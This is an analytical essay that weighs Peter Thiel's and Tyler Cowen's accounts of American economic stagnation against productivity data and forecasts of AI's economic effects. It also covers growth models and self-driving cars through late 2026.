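This is convincing for the years after 2004. It is weaker support for a slowdown that began around 1970, because both studies compare recent years with the boom just before them. Byrne and colleagues mention the economist Zvi Griliches, who pointed out that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure. But unmeasured value supports the sceptics' case only if statisticians missed more of it than before, and they missed plenty in earlier decades too. Video recorders and mobile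 phones entered the American consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by around 80 percent.

The numbers are also a small problem for Cowen's account. If the free internet was worth less than a third of the missing output even on generous assumptions, then free online fun did not replace most of what Americans lost.

### The revival of 1995 to 2004

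In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Its effect appeared in the statistics in 1995. Labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, up from about 1.5 percent from 1974 to 1994 and in line with the 2.7 percent of the post-war boom from 1947 to 1973. Like labour productivity growth, total factor productivity growth sped up and then fell back to its earlier pace.

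Whether this helps Thiel depends on where the growth happened. Slate reported that Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, found that computers and the internet had raised productivity mostly in durable goods manufacturing, which includes making computers. That would fit the two-track picture. Byrne and colleagues describe a broader boom, in which companies from factories to shops used computers to cut inventory, waste and staff.

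Shops and warehouses are part of the physical economy, so this evidence suggests that information technology had already changed some of that economy before Thiel began to complain that it had not. The technology growth that investors bet on in the 1990s did occur for about a decade, though not on the scale that share prices implied. Thiel wrote in his 2011 essay that this growth "did not materialize".

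Cowen's account fits better. Byrne and colleagues write that businesses had picked the "low-hanging fruit" of that wave of computing by the mid-2000s, and that growth then slowed in about two-thirds of industries. The timing also supports Cowen. The boom came from equipment and software that businesses paid for, and free services such as Facebook and YouTube spread as it ended. But he overstated his case when he told PBS NewsHour that the decade with the internet had been the most miserable for the economy since the 1930s. That may be fair for the 2000s, but Americans were already going online in the late 1990s, when the economy was doing well.

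Computing did not fully escape the slowdown. Even after correcting prices, Byrne and colleagues found that total factor productivity growth slowed sharply after 2004 in the industries that make information technology and other investment goods. Chips kept improving, but Bloom and his colleagues found that each doubling of chip density took far more researchers than before.

Economists also disagree about whether the revival was a single event. Syverson places Cowen with Gordon, who considers it a one-off. But Syverson notes that electricity and the combustion engine raised productivity in several waves, and computing could do the same. Brynjolfsson told PBS NewsHour that Cowen was looking at mature technologies whose fast phase was over and missing the new ones just emerging. A reviewer at Econlib (2011) thought that the inventions of the previous twenty years had much further to spread.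 Ten years after the book, Cowen had moved towards this view, saying in *Tyler Cowen on the end of the Great Stagnation* (Faster, Please!) that America was probably on the cusp of another revolution, based on some mix of the internet, computers and computing power.

### From bits to atoms

In 2015, Thiel likewise told Cowen that "the most natural hope" was for information technology to broaden out and start to affect the world of atoms. In the made-up economy above, this means raising growth in the slow 90 percent, where each extra percentage point adds nine times as much to overall growth as a point in the fast sector.

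Thiel added that there would then be a question of whether technology would outpace politics or the other way round. He returned to this half-jokingly when Cowen asked him about company names. In Conversations with Tyler, he preferred the name Airbnb, which sounds harmless, to Uber, which makes people wonder what the company is above. "Maybe the law?" he suggested. Both companies use software to sell something physical, a room or a ride, so they have to deal with local rules that a search engine can ignore.

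Byrne and colleagues thought the next gains from information technology might come in health care and education. Governments pay much of the bill in both fields and decide who may practise, so better software alone may not be enough to produce those gains. Retailers could use new technology more easily in the 1990s because they rarely needed a regulator's approval to reorganise a warehouse.

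## What did each say about AI, and how has it held up?

On Conversations with Tyler in 2015, Thiel said that the way out of stagnation lay on the boundary between bits and atoms. Cowen asked, "Artificial intelligence? Biotech?" Thiel replied that "AI feels slightly overhyped" and that biotech had potential but "feels heavily regulated". He preferred self-driving cars, which he thought "would change a decent amount at the margins".

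Thiel returned to AI near the end, unprompted. An audience member had once proposed a computer simulation of the human body, and a senior official had called it a great idea but too hard. Thiel agreed that it sounded hard, then said he was sceptical of AI discussions in general. He thought AI was "still quite a bit further away than people think", and he distrusted what he saw as an extreme consensus that it was about to arrive. He also said it fitted "a little bit too much into this conventional inequality narrative", in which technology races ahead and the only problem is that computers take people's jobs. That narrative assumes rapid technological progress, which Thiel disputed.

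People always gave him the same example, the self-driving car, and he took this as a sign that "maybe there's not that much to it". He estimated that self-driving cars might replace at most 1 percent of the workforce and raise productivity by a few percent. Spread over a decade, he said, that would not be very transformative.

This fits awkwardly with his earlier answer. He had picked self-driving cars, as an alternative to AI, to end the stagnation, but now he treated them as the standard example of AI and too small to matter much. The gloomier view fits his own numbers better. A gain of 3 percent over ten years is about 0.3 points a year, while American total factor productivity growth was 1.2 points lower in the 2000s than in the 1960s, so the cars would recover about a quarter of the loss.

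Thiel could be wrong about when AI would arrive and still be right that its economic effect would be modest, so the two claims need separate tests.

### Cowen's intelligent machines

Cowen offered no view of his own on AI that day, but his 2013 book *Average Is Over* argues that intelligent machines will benefit people who work well with them and hold down the pay of most others. He expected 10 to 15 percent of Americans to do extremely well, while the rest lived on flat or falling wages with plenty of cheap entertainment. One of his models for working with machines was freestyle chess, in which people team up with computers. A modest player who knows when to trust the computer can beat a much stronger player.

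Thiel's complaint about the inequality narrative applies to this argument, though he did not name Cowen and may not have been thinking of him. He also told the audience that he blamed rising inequality more on globalisation than on technology.

I don't think Thiel's objection weakens the book much. Machines can move income from one group of workers to another without raising the total very much, so Cowen could believe in both stagnation and a widening gap. The objection is stronger against people who think technology is already making the whole economy grow quickly.

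### Thiel after 2015

Thiel gave a fuller account in *Conversations with Bill Kristol* (2016). He called AI a "buzzword" because people used it for anything from the next generation of computers to the last computer humans would ever build. He thought the next generation raised ordinary questions about automation, but he compared the arrival of the last computer to extraterrestrials landing, when nobody would first ask about the unemployment rate. He made the same comparison in a lecture excerpted in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, after someone asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk. The person who posted the excerpt thought Thiel was less worried than Musk because Thiel believed such a machine was very distant.

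Past predictions gave Thiel reason to doubt the optimism about AI. He told Kristol that people had predicted in 1970 that computers would understand language within a decade, and could have said the same in 1980. He also saw the excitement about AI as a symptom of stagnation, since people who expect a machine to solve everything may have given up on solving problems themselves. That may be true of some people, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines would work.

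His specific technical judgments have held up less well. He said that translation based on really understanding meaning "still seems very far away", because Google's translator mostly borrowed from human translations. Google began replacing that system with a neural network a few months later. He also doubted that hardware was the obstacle, and suggested that a fairly simple theory of the mind, if one existed, could perhaps have run on a computer from the 1970s or 1980s. Today's language models do use fairly simple learning rules, but they need far more computing power than any machine of that period had.

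Thiel's more hopeful argument was that computers complement people. He said that we compete with those who are like us, so a hundred clones of yourself would be alarming in a way that a computer is not. His argument depends on computers staying different from us, but a model that drafts contracts and writes software is much more like an office worker than anything available in 2016.

Thiel raised his estimate for self-driving cars slightly, to 1.5 or 2 percent of the workforce and perhaps 5 percent of GDP, partly because people could work on the way to the office. He still found it "strangely unambitious" that no one could imagine a more transformative change.

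Thiel was nonetheless interested in AI. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, which introduces extracts from a 2024 podcast, describes him as an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of machines smarter than people. In his second conversation with Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), he said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously", but he found a totalitarian world government at least as scary. That fits his cultural explanation of the slowdown, because a frightened government with no rivals could stop a technology everywhere at once.

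In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat for *The New York Times*, Thiel guessed that AI was about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s. He thought the internet had added perhaps a percentage point a year to growth for ten or fifteen years. He was not sure a similar boost from AI would be enough to end the stagnation, but he wanted AI anyway because he saw so little else happening.

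By then he had stopped saying that AI was far off and mainly doubted how large its effect would be. But his figure of an extra percentage point of growth a year is larger than he made it sound. GDP per head grew only 0.6 points a year more slowly after 1973 than in the post-war boom, so an extra point would more than close that gap for as long as it lasted.

### Cowen's half a point

Cowen became much more enthusiastic about AI than Thiel, but his growth forecast is lower. In April 2025 he wrote on Marginal Revolution that OpenAI's o3 model was already artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He added that reaching this point was not much of a social event in itself, because people would take a long time to learn to use the technology properly.

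*The economic impact of AI*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, explains the delay by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. A profitable steel factory may need a railway nearby, and the railway needs an agreed track width. Each of these steps takes time and can't easily be skipped.

At a conference in New York in May 2026, Cowen forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent a year, not to the 20 or 40 percent that he said some people in Silicon Valley claim (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). His reason was that government, higher education, health care and non-profits, which make up 40 to 50 percent of GDP, would be "very slow to adjust". He thought the extra half point would still be enough to bring the national debt under control.

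The reason does not get him all the way to the number. Suppose half the economy gains nothing from AI and keeps growing at 2 percent. If the other half grew at 20 percent, the total would grow at about 11 percent:

(0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 11%

For overall growth to be 2.5 percent, the half of the economy that adjusts has to grow at only 3 percent. Slow institutions in the other half can cut 20 percent growth roughly in half, but not to 2.5 percent. Cowen must also expect modest gains in the half that adjusts, or think that the slow half holds it back.

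Half a point would recover most of the 0.6-point slowdown in GDP per head, if population growth stayed the same, but less than half of the fall in total factor productivity growth.

Cowen still holds part of the argument about jobs he made in *Average Is Over*. He expects no mass unemployment, and he still thinks the winners will be people who take the initiative and work out how to use the machines. But he now counts Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners among the likely losers, and expects the "egghead class" to fall in status.

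In August 2026, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that a friend had asked him what could stop or seriously slow AI, and he answered, "Not much." An AI-focused hedge fund had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, and Cowen thought one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but he pointed out that Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. The comparison is reasonable, but it also gives a reason to be less optimistic about the wider economy, since the productivity boom of the 1990s faded within a few years of that crash even though the internet kept improving.

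### Weak links and rival forecasts

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out how slow parts of an economy could hold back fast ones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

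Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. Producing anything takes many tasks, and output depends on all of them:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes every task essential.

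With two tasks and σ equal to one half, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks start at 2, output is 1. Raising the first task tenfold, to 20, increases output to about 1.8. Raising it to infinity increases output only to 2, because the second task has not improved.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call the paper preliminary. To identify which tasks firms had automated, they asked ChatGPT, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

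The cautious simulation reaches the same 2.5 percent as Cowen's forecast, but only after almost fifty years. Cowen is therefore more optimistic than he sounds when compared with people in Silicon Valley.

Another of Jones's calculations is closer to Cowen's view. In one illustrative case, replacing all cognitive labour with AI would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. Spread over thirty years, that one-off increase would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

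Two other economists, Moll and Imas (2026), expect more growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they call 4 to 5 percent a year a "more reasonable baseline" for the next ten to fifteen years, though they say it is not a forecast. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in that time. They quote higher figures from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested 10 to 15 percent, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested 30 percent or more.

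Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth needs several conditions to hold at once. For example, automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. The second condition is hard to meet because people usually spend a smaller share of their money on things that become very cheap. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

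Moll and Imas present their baseline as a correction to hype, but its 4.7 percent growth would be extraordinary. The economy would double in fifteen years, and even in the post-war boom growth was only 2.5 percent per head. If they are right, the stagnation is about to end by almost any measure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares a wider set of forecasts, including one of Cowen's, and finds that the gap between them approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

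### Has AI arrived?

Thiel's 2015 judgment of AI's capability has held up badly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The tasks are mostly about software, and the newer ones have answers that METR can check, so the figure does not mean that a model can do every job that takes a skilled person 27 hours.

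The evidence from mathematics is more striking. As Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that one of its models had found the central algorithm with no human input. In November 2026, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

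In fairness to Thiel, he never gave a date, and nothing like these systems had appeared by 2018. But he was talking about which technology could end a stagnation that had already lasted forty years, and eleven years is not long on that timescale.

These results also weaken Jones's matrix example, but they don't refute it, because people had identified the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an important question long before any AI worked on it. If models also become good at choosing problems, research will have one fewer weak link, though hospitals and building sites will still have theirs.

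### Has AI changed the economy?

Thiel's doubts about AI's economic effect seem to have held up better so far. Output per hour in American businesses rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the 1.3 percent a year recorded in 2005–15, but below the 2.8 percent of 1995–2004. It is also at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth did not rise along with AI models' abilities.

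Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. For the whole year to average 2.1 percent, the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6. Because quarterly growth varies this much, it will take years to detect the half a percentage point that Cowen predicts.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much building data centres has added to GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra investment. He found that it had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock-market boom. The estimate is small because he assumes that companies import about three quarters of what they buy for the data centres.

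These figures measure spending and leave out any gain from people using AI at work. A country could get the same boost by building data centres it never used. Furman believes productivity gains have begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Both men would have predicted roughly this, so it doesn't help much in choosing between their accounts. It doesn't rule out the faster forecasts either, since computers took decades to affect the productivity statistics and most of the abilities described above are less than two years old.

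### Thiel's self-driving cars

Self-driving cars now work, which many people did not expect after years of missed deadlines. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

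The 270 million miles that Waymo took years to build up equal about a hundredth of one percent of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. Thiel had imagined self-driving cars spreading over a decade, but more than a decade later they have barely begun to spread, so his estimate that they would add a few percent to productivity remains untested.

Regulators can still hold driverless cars back. Fortune also reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, and that Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. Thiel wondered in 2015 whether technology would outpace politics, and he usually blames regulators for being too cautious. But in this case several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, though Waymo says no collisions or injuries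 resulted. A week after the ban, the taxis were still running on city streets.
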